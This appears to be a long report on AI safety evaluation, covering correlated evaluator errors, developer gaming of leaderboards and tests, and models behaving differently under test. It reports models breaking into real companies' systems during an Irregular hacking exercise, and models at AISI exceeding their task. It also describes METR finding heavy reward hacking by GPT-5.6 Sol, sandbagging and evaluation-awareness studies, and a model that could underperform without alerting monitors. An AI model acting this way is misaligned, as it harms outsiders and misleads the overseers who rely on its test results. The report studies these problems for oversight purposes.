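| Any number | Less than 2.56 |

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers. On two other datasets, the effective numbers were 2.35 and 2.48.

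Unlike these judges of text, an evaluation organisation chooses tasks, builds a harness and spends days following up odd behaviour. This work could make its errors less like another evaluator's, or more like them if both use the same tools. Human labellers also disagreed on some of the pairs, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The figure of 0.391 is therefore more relevant to the single step in which evaluators let AI models mark the answers, and is not an estimate of the overlap between, say, AISI and SecureBio.

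*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that, across all the leading models it tested, those from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company, so using judges from different companies does not solve the problem. The paper's main panel had ten judges, made by combining five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

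A panel can have a high effective number and still be less accurate than a smaller panel. Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with five weaker ones, which raised the effective number to 3.83. On a general benchmark, this panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a safety dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the larger panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%.

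### Overlap between benchmarks

Benchmarks can be redundant too. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each with two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the 16 combinations. They then selected benchmarks one at a time. Once they had 12, each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12, so it added little to the ranking.

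The number 12 depends on the threshold of 0.7, and a stricter one would have kept more. The correlations are also between scores, not errors. Two benchmarks may rank models alike because both rank them correctly, and a hacking benchmark can still provide information about hacking that a general programming test with a similar ranking doesn't. Shi and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks of specialised skills, such as laboratory biology, were hard to predict from the other benchmarks.

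Safety benchmarks may even have too little in common. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but last on a measure of whether it recognises harmless behaviour as harmless. The correlation between these two rankings was 0.02. The two tests measure different things, so a good result on one does not confirm a good result on the other.

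### Why the average correlation is not enough

The most important number for a release decision is the chance that every evaluator misses the same danger. The average correlation between evaluators' misses does not determine that chance. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous models, and the correlation between any two evaluators' misses is 0.25. Both columns below match these figures.

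| What happens to a dangerous model | Misses spread out | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three flag it | 64% | 56% |
| Exactly one misses it | 12% | 36% |
| Exactly two miss it | 24% | 0% |
| All three miss it | 0% | 8% |

The effective number is 2 in both cases. But if any flag blocks release, the decision-maker releases none of the dangerous models when the misses are spread out and 8% of them when the evaluators share a blind spot. Under majority voting, the decision-maker releases 24% in the first case and 8% in the second. A decision-maker who knows only the correlation can't tell which rule is safer.

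*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result for three or more AI models and measures how much it matters. All 67 AI models tested failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. There was no gap for pairs of AI models, but it grew as Chen added more. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

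Question format also mattered. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions and asked them again, all the models failed on the same ten. When many models guess among a few options, one will often be right by luck, which hides gaps in knowledge that they all share. Chen tested models solving problems, not evaluators looking for dangers, but evaluators who rely on multiple-choice tests could likewise overestimate how well they make up for each other's blind spots.

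Chen explains such results with a simple model in which no one can solve some of the problems and errors on the rest are independent. If the same is true of evaluators, their shared failures limit how far clean reports can lower the probability of danger, just as untested dangers do. If a tenth of dangerous models look exactly like safe ones to every evaluator, even an endless series of clean reports would lower the probability in the shared example only to 2.4%, which is still too high for release.

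Evaluators can also look independent until something they all depend on fails. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes simulated panels of three AI reviewers that decide by majority. The panels normally failed on at most about 1% of unsafe tasks. When the reviewers shared a faulty input, such as a wrong observation or a broken tool, the failure rate rose to between 82% and 99.6%, depending on the type of fault. Measuring the overlap while everything was working would have revealed almost none of this risk.

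Evaluators' errors may also be more alike when the AI model is dangerous. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that some pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors in what it calls the bad state than in the good one. By analogy, a correlation measured mostly on safe AI models would reflect shared false alarms and might understate how often evaluators miss the same danger.

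### The shared example with overlapping evaluators

In the shared example, two clean reports lower the probability of danger from 20% to 1.2%, and the decision-maker releases the model. Suppose instead that the second evaluator repeats the first one's report half the time and does independent work of the same quality the other half. A dangerous model then gets two clean reports with probability 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%, instead of 4%. A safe one gets them with probability 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 85.5%. The likelihood ratio of two clean reports is therefore 0.12/0.855, or 0.14, and the probability of danger falls only to 3.4%. That is above 2%, so testing has to continue.

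| Clean reports, no flags | Independent evaluators | Later evaluators repeat the first half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 1.4% |

A decision-maker who overlooked the overlap would release the model after two clean reports. This would let through 24 of 200 dangerous models, compared with 8 if the evaluators were independent. The correlation between the two evaluators is 0.5, so by the formula they are worth 1.33 independent ones.

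The choice of the third evaluator now matters more. With the losses used earlier, an independent third report would reduce the expected loss by 0.28, which is more than its cost of 0.16. If the third evaluator also repeats the first evaluator's result half the time, its report would reduce the expected loss by only 0.14, which is less than its cost. Further testing is therefore worthwhile only with an evaluator who works differently.

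Similar tests weaken the evidence from reports that agree, but not from reports that disagree. If the first report is clean and the second is a flag, the second evaluator can't have repeated the first, so the probability of danger is 31%, the same as with independent evaluators.

### The case for sharing

Without common tools, a decision-maker may be unable to tell whether two reports differ because the models differ or because the tests do. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators who compare models always mark the answers the same way. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because an evaluator may have to adapt them to a model to measure its best performance.

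Sharing also helps evaluators who would otherwise elicit a model's capabilities poorly. OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its software for running a model on programming tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the software running it condensed earlier parts of a long task instead of losing them.

Sharing tools can improve evaluators' tests enough to outweigh the overlap it creates. Suppose evaluators that build their own tools have a sensitivity of 60% and err independently, while shared tools raise sensitivity to 80% but make the second evaluator repeat the first half the time. If the false-alarm rate is 10% in both cases, the probability of danger after two clean reports is 4.7% without sharing and 3.4% with it. Sharing remains better unless the second evaluator repeats the first more than about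 84% of the time. But if evaluators could reach a sensitivity of 70% with their own tools, the probability without sharing would fall to 2.7%, and separate work would be better.

It is uncertain how much a common harness reduces evaluators' independence. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, scores varied about five times as much between models as between harnesses, which suggests that the harness has a modest effect on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's example suggests that the effect can be much larger in long attacks.

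Codex is therefore a useful minimum, but making it the standard setup is risky. If every evaluator stopped at the Codex baseline, they would all inherit its weaknesses, and its maker is also the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI asks for Codex only as a minimum. AISI went further when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, using Codex to build a custom harness that repeatedly applied a successful method of bypassing them. An evaluator with a short deadline could run the baseline first and spend the rest of its time on methods that no one else is using.

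### One testing firm and four developers

In the summer of 2026, a fault at one contractor, Irregular, affected four developers. Irregular tests whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that it was founded in 2023, has about 35 employees, and has worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

OpenAI (2026) described the fault on 4 August. Irregular had given models a hacking exercise and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and OpenAI's model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

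| Developer | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three incidents, including an attack on a company with the same name as the fictional target | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target | 4 August |
| Meta | A model breached one company | First week of August |
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, once because of a matching name and twice with credentials it found online | 18 September |

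The evidence of a common cause is good, but most of it comes from Irregular. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August the firm described the first three developers' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular later confirmed that Google's breaches were part of the same problem, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The exercise was meant to test whether a model could help a malicious employee gain unauthorised access, according to Calcalist. OpenAI's statement partly supports this account by mentioning related incidents at other developers in the same testing environment, but OpenAI had learned of them from Irregular.

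Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the developers disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, although Irregular had informed them in late July. During that time, an outsider could easily have mistaken one fault for several unrelated ones.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, said the firm had fixed the problem and was continuing its audit. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the firm did not say how many incidents there had been, and had earlier declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular argued that the cases were not materially separate because they came from one scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is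 right that one cause can harm many victims, but the common cause matters more than the number of cases when judging how much independent evidence they provide.

Four developers' models attacked real companies, but they all faced the same exercise with the same misleading instructions, so the attacks are not four separate signs that models ignore the limits of a test. An incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives more independent support. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and named the systems that were in scope, yet its investigation found 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several with differing circumstances.

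The fault in the Irregular case could have distorted scores. A model with internet access might find tools or credentials that raise its score, or waste its attempts on the wrong website. If several evaluators had used this environment to test one model, they could all have reported the same distorted result. The case is not, however, an example of several evaluators missing the same danger in one model. The published accounts concern harm to outsiders and don't establish that any model received a wrong score.

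A shared contractor can also leave several developers without a report at the same time. Irregular paused the affected evaluations. AISI separately paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the end of September. A developer that relied on these two evaluators for evidence about hacking would have had a gap in that evidence in August, even though the evaluators' problems had different causes.

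### Choosing evaluators whose errors differ

A weaker evaluator with a different method can add more than a strong one that repeats earlier work. In the shared example, the overlapping second evaluator has a sensitivity of 80%. Replacing it with an independent evaluator that has the same false-alarm rate would lower the probability of danger after two clean reports, provided the new evaluator's sensitivity was above about 43%. At a sensitivity of 60%, the probability would be 2.4%, compared with 3.4% for the overlapping evaluator. To assess the danger of misuse in biology, a decision-maker could combine an automated test of knowledge with an experiment that measures how much the model helps people carry out a task.

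The methods should differ, but they still have to measure the same danger. In the study by Wang and colleagues, AgentHarm scores correlated fairly well (0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge) with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests after attempts to bypass their safeguards. Both tests measure harmful compliance, so together they check for that danger better than two unrelated tests that are both labeled "safety".

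Each evaluator should also reserve some tests that neither the developer nor the other evaluators have seen. A common set of tasks would keep the results comparable, and the private tests could find what the common set misses. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data that isn't public, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Sharing the same hidden data among several evaluators would protect against models that had memorised the answers, but not against a weakness in the data itself.

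Decision-makers also need to know which reports depend on the same contractor, judge and software. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that buyers ask whether an evaluator could later identify the test runs that used a faulty configuration. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 runs to find its three incidents. If evaluators recorded their configurations in a common format, then when one found a fault, decision-makers could immediately identify which of the others' reports were in doubt.

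Estimating overlap requires cases in which the right answer is known from an outside source. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores and disagreements alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. When all the evaluators clear a model, their reports look the same whether they are right or wrong.

To estimate how often evaluators miss the same problems, a decision-maker could ask them to retest checkpoints of earlier models containing 100 known problems, some discovered after release and others planted on purpose. If two evaluators each miss 20 and their errors are independent, they should miss about 4 of the same problems, so the second would find about 16 of the 20 that the first missed. If they miss 12 of the same problems, the second finds only 8.

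Counting whole models instead of individual problems would give a much poorer estimate. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures with the first seven models they tested, but 0.02 with 18 models.

The count should include the problems that every evaluator missed, since that number can't be worked out from the correlation between pairs. Even if no problem was missed by all of them in 100 independent cases, the rule of three from the section on rare dangers would rule out only a rate above about 3%. The true rate could also be higher on a new model, because planted problems include only those someone has thought of, and a model that recognises tests may hide problems from every evaluator.

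## How a developer can game a series of evaluations

Even when evaluators use different, well-designed tests, their results can mislead the decision-maker if the developer controls how often they test, which model they get and what they publish. A developer can exploit this control in four main ways.

| What the developer does | Is it documented for frontier models? | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
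| Retests until a model passes | On a leaderboard, where developers tried many versions; possible in safety tests | Even a dangerous model will probably pass eventually |
| Chooses what to disclose | On the same leaderboard; agreements with safety evaluators leave room for it | Readers mistake the best results for typical ones |
| Repairs only the failures a test revealed | Possible | Passing the same test again proves little |
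| Has a different checkpoint tested from the one it releases | On the same leaderboard; possible in safety tests | The report may not apply to the released model |

The leaderboard ranks models by how much people like their answers. In the documented cases, developers used these methods to improve a public ranking. The cases don't establish whether anyone has used the methods to pass a safety test.

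### Testing until the model passes

Resubmitting a model until it passes has the same effect as the ratings shopping described earlier. If independent tests each catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, a dangerous model has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least one of three tests and a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. The last column of the next table applies this to the shared example, in which the probability of danger starts at 20%, each test has a 10% false-alarm rate, and the reader sees only that the model passed.

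| Attempts allowed | Dangerous model passes at least once | Safe model passes at least once | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 18.2% |

With only two attempts, the probability of danger after a pass already exceeds 6.7%, the threshold for release when no more evidence is available.

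A reader who knows the full record can judge the danger much better. The probability of danger is 5.3% if the model passed at the first attempt, 31% if it passed after one failure and 78% if it passed after two. If the developer hides the failures, a reader can't tell these three cases apart.

Resubmission helps a developer less when the tests are similar, though similarity also makes agreement between evaluators less informative. If each retest repeats the first verdict half the time, a dangerous model passes at least once in three attempts 35% of the time, instead of 49% with independent tests.

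Retesting a model after a real repair is different from retesting an unchanged model. In the shared example, a flag raises the probability of danger to 67%. Suppose the developer then makes a repair that removes the danger from 70% of dangerous models and does no damage. The probability falls back to 20% before the retest, and a clean report from a fresh test lowers it to 5.3%. If the developer had changed nothing, the same report would have left it at 31%. The decision-maker therefore needs to know what the developer changed between the two tests.

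### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions there and published a score only for the version they chose. The researchers counted 10 private versions that Google tested between January and March 2025, and 27 that Meta tested in the same period as it prepared to launch Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 including versions on a separate leaderboard for images.

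Several employees of Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, co-wrote the paper. They submitted one Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that could hide the lower score would have gained several places each time.

LMArena's operators disputed the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any developer could test several versions if there was capacity, and that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary statistical noise.

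The size of the advantage is also in dispute. The paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

The margins of error in Cohere's experiment were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 equally good models would score a little over 20 points too high on average. LMArena's estimate is lower because LMArena assumed more votes and therefore less noise. Both figures include only the gain from luck. A developer can also gain by finding a version that voters really prefer, and new votes would not remove that gain. LMArena considers finding such a version a benefit of testing.

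A developer that picks the checkpoint with the best safety result may have found one that is safer, one that was lucky, or one that is better only at that test. Repeating the test would show whether the result was luck, but only a different test of the same danger could show whether the improvement extends beyond the original questions.

A developer can also influence the result by steering what evaluators test. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants playing researchers could use private information to select a favourable sample and win approval. Their behaviour largely matched the theory's predictions, but that of the participants judging their results differed significantly from them. A developer that knew its safeguards were weak in some languages could similarly encourage evaluators to focus on English. Publishing every result would not reveal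 this, because each result would be accurate.

### Repairing only what the test found

Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible attack prompts get past a model's safeguards. An evaluator tries 100 of the 1,000 and finds two that work. If the developer blocks only those two, the model will pass the same test, although the other 18 still work. A fresh random sample of 100 from the untested 900 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

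The developer may do this without meaning to cheat. It may believe it has fixed the underlying weakness, and sometimes it will have. The old test can't show whether it has, because the model would pass either way.

Training a model on material that resembles a test can greatly raise its score on that test. In an experiment by Singh, Nan and colleagues, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of those on Chatbot Arena. LMArena objects that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that scores on the live Chatbot Arena site would rise as much.

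Even a live test can repeat prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received from the site in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

### How feedback wears out a hidden test

A held-out test, whose content neither the developer nor the model has seen, gives a fair estimate of performance if the developer chose the model without using earlier results from that test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how repeated use breaks this condition. The developer learns something about the hidden questions from each score and uses it to choose its next submission.

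A developer can raise its score on a hidden test without seeing the questions or learning anything that would help with new ones. In an extreme case, a developer submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It reverses every answer on each sheet that scores below 50%, then submits the majority answer to each question. This final sheet will score about 60%, or about 69% if the developer starts with 400 random sheets. A developer that keeps only the changes that raise a model's score can inflate the score in the same way, but more slowly.

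Limiting the feedback slows this process. Dwork and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how many sequences of answers the developer could have received. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a seriously wrong result for a model chosen without using the test's answers. After 10 pass-or-fail answers, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, so the chance of a seriously wrong result for the final model is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After 20 answers, there are over a million possible sequences, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

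But if at most one of those 20 answers can be a failure, there are only 21 possible sequences, and the chance of misjudgement is at most about 0.002%. A list of which tasks a model failed reveals far more. With 100 tasks, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, so a single detailed report can remove the guarantee entirely.

Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method uses this principle. It compares a model's performance on the developer's own data with its performance on the hidden data. If the two results are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the developer gets the hidden-data result with random noise added. The number of queries the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden test, provided the two results fail to match only a limited number of times.

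In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar method for machine learning competitions. The leaderboard gives a participant a new score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin. Blum and Hardt tested this method on submissions from a real competition. They say the usual alternatives, rounding scores and limiting how often people can submit, are poorly understood.

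A participant with several accounts gets more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data sufficient to keep the Ladder accurate grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Evaluators that share a hidden test create the same problem if each reports separately to the developer. Three such evaluators would need about three times as much test data for the same guarantee.

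These methods keep a score accurate for the kind of questions in the hidden test. They can't correct a test that omits an important danger. They also slow down repairs, since a developer that learns only that its model failed has to search for the fault itself. An evaluator could reduce this delay by dividing its tasks into two sets. It would report failures on the first set in full so that the developer could fix them, and give only a pass or fail on the second. If the second set exposed an urgent danger, the evaluator would have to disclose the details and replace the tasks it had revealed.

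### Testing one version and releasing another

In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena differed from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators added the released version for separate testing.

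Safety evaluators often test an earlier checkpoint because the final one isn't ready, as METR did with GPT-4.5. This isn't necessarily deceptive if the report identifies the checkpoint, but it still weakens the evidence about the final model.

In the shared example, two clean reports lower the probability of danger to 1.2%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer releases a substantially different model, about which the reports provide no evidence. The probability of danger is then 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.1%, which is above the 2% limit for release. Even a 5% chance of substitution would put it above the limit. If the developer switched versions because it expected the released one to fail, the probability of danger would be higher.

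Since at least April 2026, Arena (2026) has required written confirmation that models it lists before public release are identical to the versions later released. It removes a model from the leaderboard if the two versions differ. For a safety test, removal after release may come too late, so the evaluator should check the final version before launch. It could do this by rerunning a random sample of its tasks, which would cause some delay and require access to one more checkpoint.

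### Who decides when there is enough evidence

A developer that hides nothing can still gain by choosing when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani analyse this problem in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), where a drug company pays for trials, all the results are public, and a regulator approves or rejects the drug. The company benefits from approval whether or not the drug is good, while the regulator wants to approve only good drugs. Henry and Ottaviani adapt Wald's problem of when to stop testing by dividing his single decision-maker into these two parties.

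If the company can make one take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the regulator to approve the drug. In the shared example, that point is a 6.7% probability of danger. Suppose testing is free and evidence arrives in small steps. The developer tests until the probability falls to 6.7% or the model proves to be dangerous. The final probabilities must average 20%, so if *s* is the share of models released,

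0.067*s* + (1 − *s*) = 0.20.

This gives an *s* of 86%. The developer releases every safe model and 29% of the dangerous ones. If the decision-maker could commit to a standard of 2% instead, the developer would release only 8% of the dangerous ones.

When research is expensive, a regulator that can keep asking for more evidence at the company's expense sets a high standard, and the company gives up sooner after bad results. Both do better if the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, because the company then has more reason to continue. After one flag in the shared example, a developer needs three clean reports in a row to get below 6.7% and four to get below 2%. Having to get the fourth report might lead it to abandon a safe model.

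Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is costly enough, society does better when the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. If research costs nothing and delay causes no losses, society does better when the regulator commits to a standard. Evaluators' fees are small compared with the value of a frontier model, which favours commitment, but delay causes large losses, which favours the company. Their measure of social benefit counts only the company's and the regulator's gains and losses, so the case for giving the company control applies to AI only if the decision-maker's losses include the harm to the public. A developer that makes the release decision itself can also relax a standard it set earlier.

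### Registering tests and limiting attempts

Singh, Nan and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. For safety tests, a register could list the evaluator and checkpoint before each test began and add the verdict later. Readers could then distinguish a model that passed on the first attempt from one that passed after two failures, and evaluators could still keep dangerous details secret.

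Registration would give competitors some information about unreleased products. It might also encourage developers to delay outside testing until they were confident of passing, so evaluators would find real faults later. And a developer could still practice privately on its own copy of a public test.

Arena has adopted only part of this remedy. Developers cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but they can still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. If a model's votes were cast before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena already had this rule in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025).

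Singh, Nan and colleagues also suggest a limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. A developer could still test another three the following week. Even a total limit of three is generous for a safety test, because each test would need a sensitivity of 93% to keep a dangerous model's chance of passing at least once in three attempts to 20%.

A total limit of two attempts would block only 1% of safe models in the shared example. But a developer that had used both could not show that a later repair worked. The decision-maker could allow another attempt after a documented repair, but someone would have to check that the repair was real, and users would wait longer for the model.

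### Private tests that change

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer that learns which tasks an evaluator will use and concentrates its training on them. The paper proves that a fixed, published set of tasks can't guarantee the best outcome for society if the set leaves out tasks that matter, because the developer has no reason to work on the missing ones.

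One proposed remedy is to draw the tasks at random from a private collection. The developer then does best by improving its average performance on everything it thinks the evaluator might test. This can include dangers that the evaluator doesn't know about, if the developer believes they might be in the collection. But if the developer expects the tasks to cover only a narrow range, it will still prepare only for that range.

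Secrecy protects the evaluation less as the developer sees which tasks the evaluator uses. Truong and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 10 revealed in each round, this fraction is 9% after four rounds and 50% after 40. In simulations based on 48 models' answers to a public benchmark, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the gaps in its task collection, but peaked and then fell if it did.

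Using fewer tasks gives away less but makes scores noisier. Truong and colleagues suggest choosing the number of tasks *k* to minimise

σ²/*k* + *k*/(ρ*N* + *k*),

where σ² is the variance of the task scores and ρ is the rate at which the evaluator corrects its collection. With 400 possible tasks, a ρ of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5, the best number is about three. That is too few trials to detect a rare danger if each task is a single question. But a task can also be a whole set of questions, so the evaluator could draw three sets and run many trials on each.

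Writing new tasks takes time. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Changing the tasks also makes it harder to compare models over time, and outsiders can't easily check a private test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated the AI market and found that private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few.

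Evaluators could also be assigned at random. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose assigning scarce reviewers to fields such as medicine and coding by methods that airports use to make security patrols unpredictable. They have not yet tested the idea on AI evaluations. A developer couldn't safely neglect a field that might get little attention, but the evaluators would need enough expertise to cover whichever fields they were assigned.

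### Making a weak model expensive to submit

A fee for each attempt could discourage developers from submitting models they expect to fail. The market rules of Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, mentioned earlier, work similarly. A developer pays to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on the test results. Only a developer with a compliant model can expect to earn more than the fee.

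Suppose release is worth 1,000 to a developer and, as before, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time and a safe one 90%. If the developer knows its model is dangerous and must pay a fee of 200 for each attempt, it expects no profit, however often it tries. If one fee covered three attempts, it could expect a profit of 288.

A developer that is unsure about its model may still retest it unchanged in the hope that it passes. After a flag, the probability that the model is dangerous is 67%, and an unchanged model has a 43% chance of passing a fresh test. Another attempt is then worth 433 before the fee, so a fee of 450 would make it unprofitable. If the developer first made the repair described earlier, the chance of passing would be 76%, and a retest would still be worth the fee.

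For a model worth $1 billion to its developer, that fee would be $450 million per attempt. A large company might be able to pay it, but a small developer with a safe model might not. The fee would also discourage developers from using outside tests to look for faults early. An evaluator could offer cheap diagnostic tests whose results did not count towards release, and charge the full fee only for the final test. The two would need different tasks, or developers could use the cheap tests to prepare for the final one.

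## When the model behaves differently under test

Fresh questions and a check of the final checkpoint limit how much a developer can influence a test, but they don't help if the model itself behaves differently in a test than in use.

A model can raise its score by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring, or breaking the rules, instead of doing the work the evaluator wants to measure. It can lower its score by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Awareness alone doesn't change the score, but a model that can tell tests from real use could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

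In a capability test, reward hacking can cause a false alarm, and sandbagging can hide a danger. In an alignment test, the main worry is that the model behaves well only during the test.

### Cheating that raises a score

Reward hacking inflated METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, from about 6 hours to about 13. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

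| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Two evaluators with identical transcripts could report results that differ by a factor of more than 20, so a report should give the result under each method.

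METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. METR's conclusion is therefore not fully independent evidence for a decision-maker who already has OpenAI's scores.

METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find much less cheating in the same model.

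### Underperforming on purpose

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it a reason to do badly. The model had access to information suggesting that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove the ability being tested. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still correctly answered every question in both versions of one test and 99.6% of the questions in another.

Apollo also read GPT-5.5's written reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to do badly, and in none of the comparison samples that didn't. Apparently the incentive itself made the model suspect a test. GPT-5.5 often noticed the test and answered correctly anyway, which is evidence against sandbagging in that setting. But a model that suspects its honesty is being tested also has a reason to pass, so the result is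 less reassuring than if the model had suspected nothing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed the model to underperform, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. Because the model was following instructions, this doesn't show that it is inclined to sandbag. Still, an evaluator that gets a low score on a dangerous task can no longer rely on the model's written reasoning to show whether the score is genuine.

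### How often models recognise a test

Evaluators measure a model's awareness of being tested in two main ways. Apollo and OpenAI look for it in the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures.

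| Model | Test | Evidence of awareness | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's alignment tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's alignment tests | Written reasoning | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
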